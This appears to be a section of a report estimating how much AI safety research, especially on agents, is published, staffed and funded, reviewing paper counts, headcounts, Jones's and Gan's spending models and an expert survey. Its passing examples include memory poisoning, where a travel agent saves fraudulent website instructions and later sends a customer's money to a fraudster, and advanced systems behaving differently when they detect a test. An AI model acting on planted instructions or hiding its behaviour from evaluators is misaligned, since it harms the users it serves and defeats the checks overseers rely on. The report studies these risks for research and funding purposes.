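Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open research database. OpenAlex omits work that companies publish only on their own sites, so the researchers also collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

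They then searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "risk" and "testing", which cut the collection roughly in half. They used an OpenAI language model (they give three different names for it) to select the papers about safety or reliability from the remaining titles and abstracts. That left 1,178 papers, about 12 per cent of the original collection. The model also assigned each paper to one of eight categories, including alignment, testing, privacy and security, and "multi-agent and agentic safety". The definition of safety research is broad enough to include papers on biased hiring software and on making answers more reliable.

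When a paper had authors from several institutions, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. Counted this way, safety made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. This result, which appears only in a footnote, counts against the view that companies publish little on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had far more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities.

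Strauss and colleagues object mainly to the companies' choice of subjects. Corporate safety research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and much less of it covered what happened once people were using them. Only 4 per cent of corporate papers and 6 per cent of academic ones dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. With credit for joint papers divided, those shares amount to 67 corporate papers and 217 academic ones. None of the papers on AI's influence over people's behaviour covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with how companies moderate and filter content.

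The 4 and 6 per cent are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of safety research, and they come from a separate keyword search. A paper on using a language model for financial forecasts could count even if it had nothing to do with safety. The language model had classed only 18 per cent of the finance papers and 26 per cent of the medical ones as safety research, compared with about two-fifths of papers across all the topics. Safety research on these uses was therefore scarcer than the headline figures suggest. The search could also have missed relevant papers. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so an abstract that mentioned only doctors and patients might not have matched.

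The main finding about agents is a single remark in an appendix, where Strauss and colleagues write that research on the safety and reliability of agents was "notably absent" from the companies' work, despite the boom in agent products. Their sorting may exaggerate this absence, because they put each paper in only one category. A study of whether a browser agent resists hidden instructions could have been counted under testing or security. Several papers on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users too readily, were similarly counted under alignment, but the researchers ran a separate keyword search for those. They did not run one for agents.

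The collection also stops in March 2025, before many of today's agents were on sale, and it excludes system cards. A company that tested an agent thoroughly but reported the results only in its system card would appear not to have tested it.

### Do profit and fear of catastrophe explain the gap?

Strauss and colleagues suggest that the shortage of research on AI in everyday use is partly due to commercial incentives. A company has little to gain from publishing its own failures, and publishing them could give evidence to regulators and people suing it. The company also controls the records of what its systems did, so outsiders can't easily do the research instead.

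The other explanation is concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Strauss and colleagues argue that researchers with this concern see the model itself as the source of danger, so they study models in the laboratory and pay less attention to products. They say these ideas spread from companies to universities through places such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Stuart Russell works.

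The paper tested neither explanation, and its numbers only weakly support the commercial one. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet their share of papers on high-risk uses was only two percentage points higher than companies'. Universities' lack of access to company data could explain why the difference wasn't larger.

Both explanations also account better for a shortage of research on deployed products in general than for a shortage of research on agents. Researchers who worry about extinction have an obvious reason to study agents, because the scenarios they fear involve systems that pursue goals on their own. Commercial incentives could discourage research on agents, but they could also encourage it, because customers don't want an agent that buys the wrong ticket. Timing may explain more of the shortage, since research takes months to do and write up, and agents were still new when the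 count ended.

### Conference papers up to 2025

Two counts published in 2026 cover every institution with papers accepted at major AI conferences. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts for keywords and found more than 2,000 papers on AI safety in 2025, about 12 per cent of the total, up from about 600, or 9 per cent, in 2022. The number of safety papers more than tripled, but their share rose by only about a third because the conferences were also growing quickly.

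*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, shows much steeper growth. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), an increase in share of about 13-fold in five years.

The disagreement probably comes mostly from different definitions of safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard include discrimination, toxic language and factual errors, which many researchers were already studying in 2022. Silva counts discrimination as ethics and gives general reliability its own category, leaving misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk under safety. Few conference papers covered those subjects before 2023. Silva's safety and ethics papers together make up about 12 per cent of the 2025 total, the same as Chalkidis and Søgaard's share, although the conferences and methods differ.

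Silva also compared these labels with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, which used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that they called safety research, Silva's first screening classified only 27 per cent as safety. A safety share quoted without its definition could therefore be off by a factor of two or more.

Silva mainly asked whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Silva used language models to sort the papers, then ran samples through a second model from another company. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether a paper belonged in the study at all, and 85 per cent of the time on whether safety or ethics was important enough to the paper for it to stay in. The safety total is therefore more reliable as a rough figure than as an exact count.

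As the field grew, the share of safety papers on understanding how models work fell from more than half in 2020 to a third in 2025, while the share on attacking, defending, restricting and testing models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Over the six years, 72 per cent of safety papers were about interpretability (how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Monitoring, which is very important for agents, was the main subject of 18 papers. Only 0.8 per cent of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, so Silva's data support Strauss and colleagues on that point.

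Chalkidis and Søgaard, who are concerned about a different gap, found only ten papers on cognitive and mental health among about 18,000 in 2025. They suggest that academics follow the AI industry's priorities because the industry has the money, computing power and talent. This could help explain why Strauss and colleagues found so little difference between universities and companies. Chalkidis and Søgaard also suspect that researchers prefer to study harms that are easy to detect. A violent image is easier to recognise than a gradual loss of skill. Similarly, a rude answer is easier to score than a bad decision 200 steps into an agent's task. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that these explanations rest heavily on their own perception.

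### How many papers are about agents?

In Silva's results, the share of safety papers in a group called "agent foundations" fell from 17.6 per cent in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. The percentages work out at six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, so the share fell because the number of other safety papers grew. The fall doesn't show that researchers lost interest in the safety of AI agents, because agent foundations is a branch of theory about what it means for any system, even an idealised one, to have goals and make decisions. A paper in the field might never mention software that books flights.

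Silva's closest category to agent safety is multi-agent safety, which had only 19 papers in six years, less than 1 per cent of the safety total. Silva has no category for the safety of a single agent. Research on attacks against a shopping agent, for example, would probably be counted under red-teaming or adversarial robustness, along with attacks on chatbots, so the 19 papers are only part of the research on agent safety.

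Silva's count also misses a lot of this work because it leaves out workshop papers, reports from industry and preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before a journal or conference has accepted them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent safety literature as unusually heavy in preprints.

Chen and colleagues' October 2026 survey covers agents that change themselves as they work by saving memories, writing new tools or updating their models. For example, a travel-booking agent might read on a fraudulent website that an airline accepts only bank transfers, and save this as a useful fact. Months later it could send a customer's money to the fraudster, even though nobody is attacking it then. A test that checked each action separately might not find the cause.

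For their survey, Chen and colleagues sorted 683 papers by where such stored information sits and how it can cause harm. At least 577 of the papers date from 2023 or later, which is weak evidence that research on agents has grown quickly since the period Strauss and colleagues studied. A survey of a new technology will cite mostly new papers, and some of the 683 are background on language models or computer security. The collection grew by about 100 between June and September 2026, mainly because Chen and colleagues added works that they had reviewed separately or cited in the text. They warn that the total doesn't measure the size of the field, and they had low confidence in how they had sorted 549 of the papers.

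### Counting people

A public headcount from September 2025 found the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in AI safety. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. An earlier count by the same person found 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022. If both counts are roughly right, the field nearly tripled in three years, and the non-technical side grew much faster than the technical side.

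The figures come from estimates of the safety staff at 115 organisations, based mainly on the organisations' websites. They leave out most people who study AI safety in ordinary computer science departments, and many researchers in China. The estimates for listed organisations can also be wrong. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI was listed with ten technical staff, but someone who works there thought about 18 was right. The estimates for some policy institutes may be too high, because those institutes study many subjects besides safety.

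Company staff are harder to count because the companies won't give numbers. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried anyway in March 2026, and suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives a combined total of 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees.

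The estimate came from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. It used a broad definition that included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report security flaws for a reward. Even so, the search probably missed people whose profiles give little detail about their work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low, but none offered its own. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its safety staff was an undercount because safety work was spread across all its key teams.

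This objection is fair, but checking it would require better data. The 2025 headcount listed only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, a third of Glass.ai's figure. Six months of hiring might explain some of the difference, but a looser definition of safety work probably explains more. Replacing the 85 people the earlier headcount listed at the same companies with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the technical total from about 600 to 900.

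Tom Barnes guessed that 10 to 20 per cent of Google DeepMind's staff worked on safety, which is even further from Glass.ai's result. Mint puts DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000, so Barnes's guess implies 400 to 800 safety staff there, more than Glass.ai found at all four companies. Either the guess was much too high or Barnes was counting many people Glass.ai left out.

The 3.4 per cent is also a share of all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of the 11,000 employees were researchers or engineers (an assumption, since the column doesn't give their number), safety staff would equal about 7 per cent of that half. That would be close to the 6 per cent of research computing that Anthropic reported for safety.

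### Do papers, people and money tell the same story?

The table compares these measures with Anthropic's computing figure. The last column shows how much other work, staff or computing there is for each unit devoted to safety.

| What is counted | Safety share | Everything else to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by five companies, January 2020 to March 2025 (Strauss and colleagues) | 16% | 5 to 1 |
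| Papers by six universities, same period (Strauss and colleagues) | 12% | 7 to 1 |
| Papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, broad definition (Chalkidis and Søgaard) | 12% | 7 to 1 |
| Papers at ten conferences in 2025, narrow definition (Silva) | 6.4% | 15 to 1 |
| Computing used for research at Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% | 16 to 1 |
| Employees of four AI companies, March 2026 (Mint) | 3.4% | 28 to 1 |

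Safety is the smaller part on every measure, but all these ratios are far below the 163 to 1 ratio of money raised by OpenAI and Anthropic to foundation giving. This is mainly because the developers spend so much of their money on chips and data centres, which add few researchers or papers. Using the dollar ratio to describe research effort therefore exaggerates the gap.

Paper counts may instead overstate safety's share of research, because companies have more reason to hide a method that gives them an advantage than one that makes everyone's models safer. For example, a lab might run 100 research projects, ten of them on safety, and publish eight of the safety projects and 40 of the others. Safety would then make up 17 per cent of its papers but only 10 per cent of its projects. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and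 cite a Financial Times report that it was holding back research to stay competitive. If most of what it held back was about capabilities, safety's share of its papers would have risen without any extra safety work.

The number of safety papers, by Chalkidis and Søgaard's definition, and the number of people in the field both roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025. Foundation giving then roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026. The counts of papers and people can't show whether the new money has produced more research, because they stop in 2025 or early 2026 and much of the money pays for work over several years.

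AI control has received substantial funding but barely appears in conference papers. Redwood Research alone received more than $70 million for it, while Silva found two papers mainly about control at ten conferences in six years. Most of the grant money arrived after those papers were written, and researchers may publish on control elsewhere or under other labels.

Three measures of the share of safety research devoted to groups of agents give similar results, all below 2 per cent. Multi-agent safety accounts for 0.9 per cent of Silva's safety papers. In the 2025 headcount, two groups with 11 people in total specialised in multi-agent alignment, or 1.8 per cent of the technical staff. The $10 million call for multi-agent research is 0.8 per cent of the high estimate of what foundations and governments spend on safety. The close match is partly luck, because so few people work in the area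 that one new team of ten would nearly double the staff figure. Whether the area is neglected also depends on how important the problem is, so some researchers ask experts to rank research areas.

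## How much should be spent on agent safety research?

The right budget for agent safety research is S\*, defined earlier as the level at which the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm. Finding S\* requires estimating how much harm to expect and how much of it extra research would prevent. The funding ratio can't determine this budget, because the cost of building something is a poor guide to the cost of making it safe.

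There don't seem to be good estimates of either for agents. Economists have tried to produce them for AI as a whole, mostly for the worst possible harm, human extinction.

### Jones's model

Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) is the best-known attempt to answer this question, and the Platypus Economics post uses its framework. The paper starts from the value that American agencies use when they write safety rules, about $10 million for each death prevented. This value reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

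At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 per cent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). Spread over ten years, the payment comes to about 12 per cent of GDP a year. As a rough check, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 per cent, though Jones doubts that this was the ideal amount.

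The $100,000 would be a fair price for removing the whole risk. Since real spending removes only part of it, Jones writes the remaining risk as

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)]

Here x is the share of GDP spent each year, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of the risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. People give up some consumption for several years, and then the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. They should raise x until giving up a little more consumption would hurt as much as the further cut in risk would help.

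In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent, the period is ten years, and spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Jones gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the best level of spending in the baseline and when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
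|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving the initial risk roughly halves the best budget. The best budget also falls if spending is less effective, because each dollar reduces the risk by less, or if it is much more effective, because less money is needed. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent, or spending were five times less effective than in the baseline, the best amount would be zero.

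Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The justified level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in a third. People often summarise these results as a range of 1 to 8 per cent, as Impatient_Longtermist (2025) does in the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). This range is misleading because 1 per cent is the amount that Jones considers justified in most cases, while 8 per cent is the average of all cases, and many of the results lie outside it.

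In an interview with Stanford's business school, Jones put 1 per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). That is about 240 times $1.3 billion, the high estimate of what foundations and governments spend on AI safety research. Jones said "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is", but added that it is far above current spending.

However, Jones's $310 billion is for "mitigation", which covers more than research. The Covid spending in the comparison was mostly lost economic activity, so the equivalent for AI could include income that a country gives up by slowing development.

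### A problem with the arithmetic

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The equation counts ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If all ten years of cost are included, the first dollar prevents only about 40 cents of harm in the baseline, so the best amount is zero. Spending 15.8 per cent would be right if the initial risk were 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. By a rough calculation, some spending would still be worthwhile in about one in six of the simulated cases, compared with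 two in three in the paper.

This correction weakens the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't show that current spending is high enough. In Jones's risk formula, the first billion dollars is almost exactly as effective as the hundredth billion. In practice, early research money usually does more than later money, because people tend to try the cheapest and most promising ideas first.

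Jones also gives a simpler formula, which replaces this curve with a single number, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones thinks a fall of at least 0.01 per cent is plausible, which would take a 1 per cent risk to 0.9999 per cent. If that response stays constant, the best total budget is one-hundredth of the $100,000 that each person would pay to remove the risk. That is $1,000 per person, or $100 a year for ten years. For 340 million Americans, the total is $34 billion a year, about a ninth of $310 billion but 26 times the $1.3 billion that foundations and governments spend.

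A break-even calculation needs neither formula. Doubling that $1.3 billion for ten years would cost an extra $13 billion, the value of 1,300 American lives at the government's rate. The extra money would therefore pay for itself if it reduced the probability that everyone in the United States dies by at least about four in a million. For someone who believes the risk is 1 per cent, that means removing about one part in 2,600 of it.

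This is the most persuasive version of the economic argument. It supports spending more than today, but it doesn't establish how much more. Nobody could measure a change of four in a million, and some research might have no effect.

### Doubts about the inputs

Critics attack the probability of extinction more than any other input. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such figures make speculation look more precise than it is. They note that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions.

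The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why data can't settle how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Analysts can estimate the risk of a large terrorist attack from the record of smaller ones. Doing the same with deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that estimate would apply to current AI, and the worry is about future systems.

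In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus defends the use of probabilities, partly because they let people check later whose forecasts were accurate. This works well for forecasts about next year's AI models but badly for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to check them if extinction happened.

The effectiveness of spending is at least as uncertain and gets less attention. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP could eliminate anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent of the removable risk, a range that reflects almost complete uncertainty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) avoids the problem by assuming a perfect fix. It finds that even at a risk of about 1 per cent, society should be willing to pay at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to guarantee that AI is safe, and it calls current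 underinvestment "colossal". But even if a perfect fix is worth that much, an imperfect research programme may not be worth funding.

The $10 million value of a life is also open to challenge. It comes from decisions about small, everyday risks, and applying it to extinction assumes that everyone dying is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. People who care about future generations would consider the resulting estimate of the harm far too low.

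A donor who could spend the money anywhere would compare safety research with other ways of saving lives. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post points out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $13 billion would save 2.6 million people. To match this, doubling the safety budget would have to lower the risk of worldwide extinction by about one in 3,000, a much higher threshold than four in a million. Impatient_Longtermist accepts the point but replies that Jones was using the standard governments use to judge spending on their own citizens.

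Jones wrote the paper before joining the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* confirms the move. Anyone can check the paper's calculations. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, which would probably raise Anthropic's costs.

### Gan's model of computing power

Gan asks how an AI lab should divide its computing power. This approach avoids putting a price on human life. The model covers the 18 months between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control. In the baseline, half of the lab's computing power goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.

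Some danger accumulates every month that a powerful model is in use, and some comes with each increase in capability, however gradual. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both kinds of later danger by the same proportion. At the baseline rate, eight months of learning halves that danger. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing, because the lab gets it from studying its models in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the share of computing used for safety from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

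A regulator then allows customers to lose up to 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If the lab uses the freed computing to keep safety at a constant 14.8 per cent of its computing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51 per cent. The lab then starts by giving safety over a third of its computing and returns to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk at every later stage.

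If the initial probability is 25 per cent, the same plan lowers it to 14 per cent. It removes about half of the accumulated danger in both cases, so the second result is not independent evidence that the plan works.

The results depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which Gan had no measurement of. The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The same example gave 40 per cent for a well-regulated slowdown. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40 per cent and calculated how fast safety research would have to progress for that to happen. Under this assumption, the best plan leaves a 51 per cent probability of catastrophe, but it would leave 58 per cent if the pause lowered the risk only to 50 per cent, and 43 per cent if the pause lowered it to 30 per cent.

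Gan also varied the productivity of safety research while keeping the underlying dangers fixed and giving safety a constant 14.5 per cent of computing. At one and a half times the baseline productivity, the extra safety work cut the probability of catastrophe from 51 to 31 per cent. At half the baseline, the probability fell from 94 to 88 per cent, and at a quarter, from 98 to 97 per cent. People who make different assumptions about the productivity of safety research could therefore use this model and disagree completely about whether more computing for safety is worthwhile.

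The risk falls more slowly as customers give up more of their services. Giving up 11.5 per cent lowers it by 24 percentage points. Tripling that sacrifice lowers the risk by another 15 points, and then doubling it lowers the risk by only 6 more. Gan chose the 11.5 per cent as an input to the model, so the results show how to use a given sacrifice well, not how large it should be.

Gan finds that once capability research uses more than about 64 per cent of a lab's computing, the computing for extra safety work should be taken from capability research, because slowing it then causes relatively little delay. Gan concludes from the figure of at least 73 per cent from Anthropic's accounts, mentioned earlier, that capability research should give up the computing, although free users account for an unknown part of that figure.

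### A third, a quarter or a twentieth?

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on big technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. If Anthropic spends $13 billion a year on research computing, the upper estimate from its accounts, a third would be $4.3 billion. That is over three times what all foundations and governments spend on safety research, and more than five times what Anthropic's 6 per cent share would provide.

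The paper gives little reason for choosing a third, beyond referring to the stakes and describing the amount as comparable to funding for AI capabilities. The share also has to cover work on honest and robust systems, tests for dangerous abilities, defences against misuse, and AI that reflects the values of many populations. A third is reasonable as a way of saying that safety should be a main activity of the field, but it isn't an estimate of S\*.

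In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed legally requiring frontier developers to devote minimum shares of their computing to serving outside customers and to safety research. In its example, these shares are 70 and 25 per cent, leaving 5 per cent for capability research. Safety would get five times as much computing as capabilities, whereas the ratio at Anthropic is 16 to 1 in favour of capabilities. The proposal aims mainly to slow development at a dangerous stage, so the 25 per cent is partly a way to use computing taken from capability research.

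Companies would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of the code. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide whether each project was really about safety, because a company that used the reserved computing to improve its products would be sharing the improvements with its competitors. The group suggests starting at about 5 per cent, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raising the minimum if the arrangement works. The group put the proposals together in less than a week and calls them tentative.

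A fixed share of spending is easy to state, it grows with the company, and an executive can't quietly cut it when a rival is about to launch a product. But the danger from agents and the returns to safety research don't necessarily rise with a company's budget. If the price of chips doubled, a fixed share would double the safety budget even though the agents were no more dangerous. If a new method let companies train equally dangerous agents for a tenth of the cost, the safety budget could shrink even as more people became able to build them.

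Reserving a share of computing for safety research may also fail to provide what the research most needs. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power alone can't solve the main safety problems, and some safety research needs researchers' time much more than chips.

AI Futures Project itself would rather the government limit risk than require a fixed share for safety. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would require companies to keep that chance below a threshold, such as 1 per cent a month. The group admits that 1 per cent is enormously high compared with aviation, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The limit would give companies a reason to choose whichever safety measures lowered the risk most. But it would depend on the kind of probability estimates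 that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable to use.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests that the government specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous and treat them as thresholds. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from that work into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. This avoids paying for a large safety programme before it is needed, but because research takes time, a programme that starts at the threshold may produce results too late.

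### The case against spending more

Some critics reject the premise that advanced AI is likely to escape human control. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismissed the AI Futures Project's plan for a temporary international pause for this reason. If these critics are right, most of the benefit in Jones's and Gan's calculations disappears. The July 2026 test makes it harder to claim that agents won't act against people's interests, but it doesn't show that they could cause a catastrophe. Someone could accept the test results and still expect the harm from agents to resemble ordinary cybercrime.

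A second objection is that safety research also makes AI more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. The AI Futures Project expects most research to advance both safety and capabilities. It assumes that devoting 25 per cent of computing to safety would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5 per cent to capability research. In one test, Gan also assumed that computing used for safety advances capabilities a fifth as much as computing used for capability research. With the safety share unchanged, this spillover raised the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model only from 58.1 to 58.7 per cent.

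One side effect of safety research could be that people use agents more. Suppose research halves an office agent's rate of serious mistakes, and companies respond by giving it ten times as many tasks. The agent would then make five times as many serious mistakes. The extra tasks might still be worth having, but counting only the lower error rate would overstate how much the research improved safety.

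For everyday agents, the strongest objection is that ordinary product testing is enough. When the people harmed are customers, as with the Comet browser, the seller already has good reason to find and fix faults, so publicly funded research might add little.

Testing is much weaker against rare failures. If an agent completed 122 runs, the number in the July test, without a serious failure, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence only that its serious failure rate was below about 2.4 per cent. If a million people each used an agent with a 2.4 per cent failure rate once a day, it would fail 24,000 times a day. Bengio and colleagues add that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it is absent, and that an advanced system might behave differently when it detects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem with the newer Claude models. Safety research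 produces better testing methods, so relying on product testing is partly a reason to fund that research.

Even people who think more research is worthwhile may doubt that the field could use a sudden increase in funding well. If it couldn't, additional funding would produce less benefit per dollar.

### How much of this applies to agents?

The catastrophes in these models mostly involve agents. Gan models a loss of control over systems that automate AI research, and Bengio and colleagues focus on AI that pursues goals and acts by itself. Jones also includes people using AI to design a deadly virus, which a chatbot might help with. Nobody has worked out how much of Jones's 1 per cent comes from agents, so any share of the $34 billion assigned to agent safety would be a guess.

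The models also leave out everyday harm, such as stolen card details, deleted files and fraudulent messages. They don't specifically address groups of agents owned by different companies, where no single developer may be responsible for a failure. An ordinary estimate of expected losses is more useful for these harms than a probability of extinction.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this approach for organisations that run agents. It applies a result that Gordon and Loeb derived for information security in 2002. They found that, under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss on preventing that loss, and often much less, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. An airline that expects its agents to cause $1 million of losses a year should therefore spend at most about $370,000 on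 controlling them.

Extending this rule to the whole field gives a rough test for overspending. Spending $1.3 billion a year on agent safety research would be too much if agents' expected harm were below about $3.5 billion a year. For the $10 million multi-agent call, the threshold is about $27 million. These expected losses must include harm to outsiders and a small chance of very large losses, which an airline's own accounts would leave out. The rule only sets a ceiling, so higher losses wouldn't prove that the field is underfunded. Applying it also requires records of what agents did and what damage followed, which few organisations publish.

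A funder can judge a single project without knowing the ideal budget for the field. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $10 million programme pays for itself by preventing one expected death, $10 million in financial losses, or a mix of the two worth that much. The same test applies to a project on how thousands of agents trade with each other and to one on whether a single agent tells the truth, but the harm at stake and the chance of progress may be very different.

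## Which areas of agent safety research are most neglected?

The most neglected area is probably the study of how agents with different owners interact. Only about 10 to 25 people seem to have worked full time on the safety of groups of agents in 2025, although specialists rated it nearly as important as subjects with far more researchers. Studies of agents in ordinary use, ways to trace an agent to its owner, and test environments that many research groups can share also get little attention. Testing single agents before release and building tools that let a company monitor its own agents looked neglected a few years ago, but no longer do.

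### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

An area's importance is how much harm solving its problems would eliminate. Its tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra money would buy. Its neglectedness is how little money or work it receives relative to its importance.

Important areas often attract many researchers because people can see that they matter. For example, more than 100 people worked full time on testing what AI models can do, with money from "basically everyone", according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual list of research by the consultancy Arb Research. An area can also have few researchers because it doesn't matter. Hardly anyone studies how agents choose fonts, and the subject isn't important enough for donors to fund.

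Neglectedness matters to donors because of diminishing returns. Suppose two areas have equally serious problems, but one has a budget of $100 million a year and the other has $2 million. If each doubling of an area's budget prevents the same amount of harm, the benefit of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the budget, so that dollar does 50 times as much good in the smaller area. The real advantage may be much less. The smaller area may have little funding because nobody has a promising idea, or because nothing useful costs less than $50 million.

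### What 53 experts thought

The most direct attempt to rank areas is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), from IAPS, the think tank that published *AI Agent Governance*. It divides technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate these areas, 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the broad categories they knew best and could skip unfamiliar areas. They made 546 assessments, or about five per area on average.

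For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million in extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score of up to 25.

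The table shows the areas that deal with agents and two closely related areas, the control of untrusted models and defences against prompt injection. The number of raters is in brackets, and the ranks are out of the 76 areas with enough ratings to be included.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 |
| Multi-agent evaluation | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 | 7 |
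| Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 | 8 |
| Safety in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 | 11 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 | 15 |
| Transparency and communication between agents | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 | 16 |
| Collusion and collective behaviour | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 16.83 | 17 |
| Network effects among agents | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 16.61 | 18 |
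| Safety of the tools agents use | 4.11 (9) | 3.89 (9) | 15.99 | 20 |
| Agents with vague or shifting goals | 4.17 (6) | 3.67 (6) | 15.28 | 26 |
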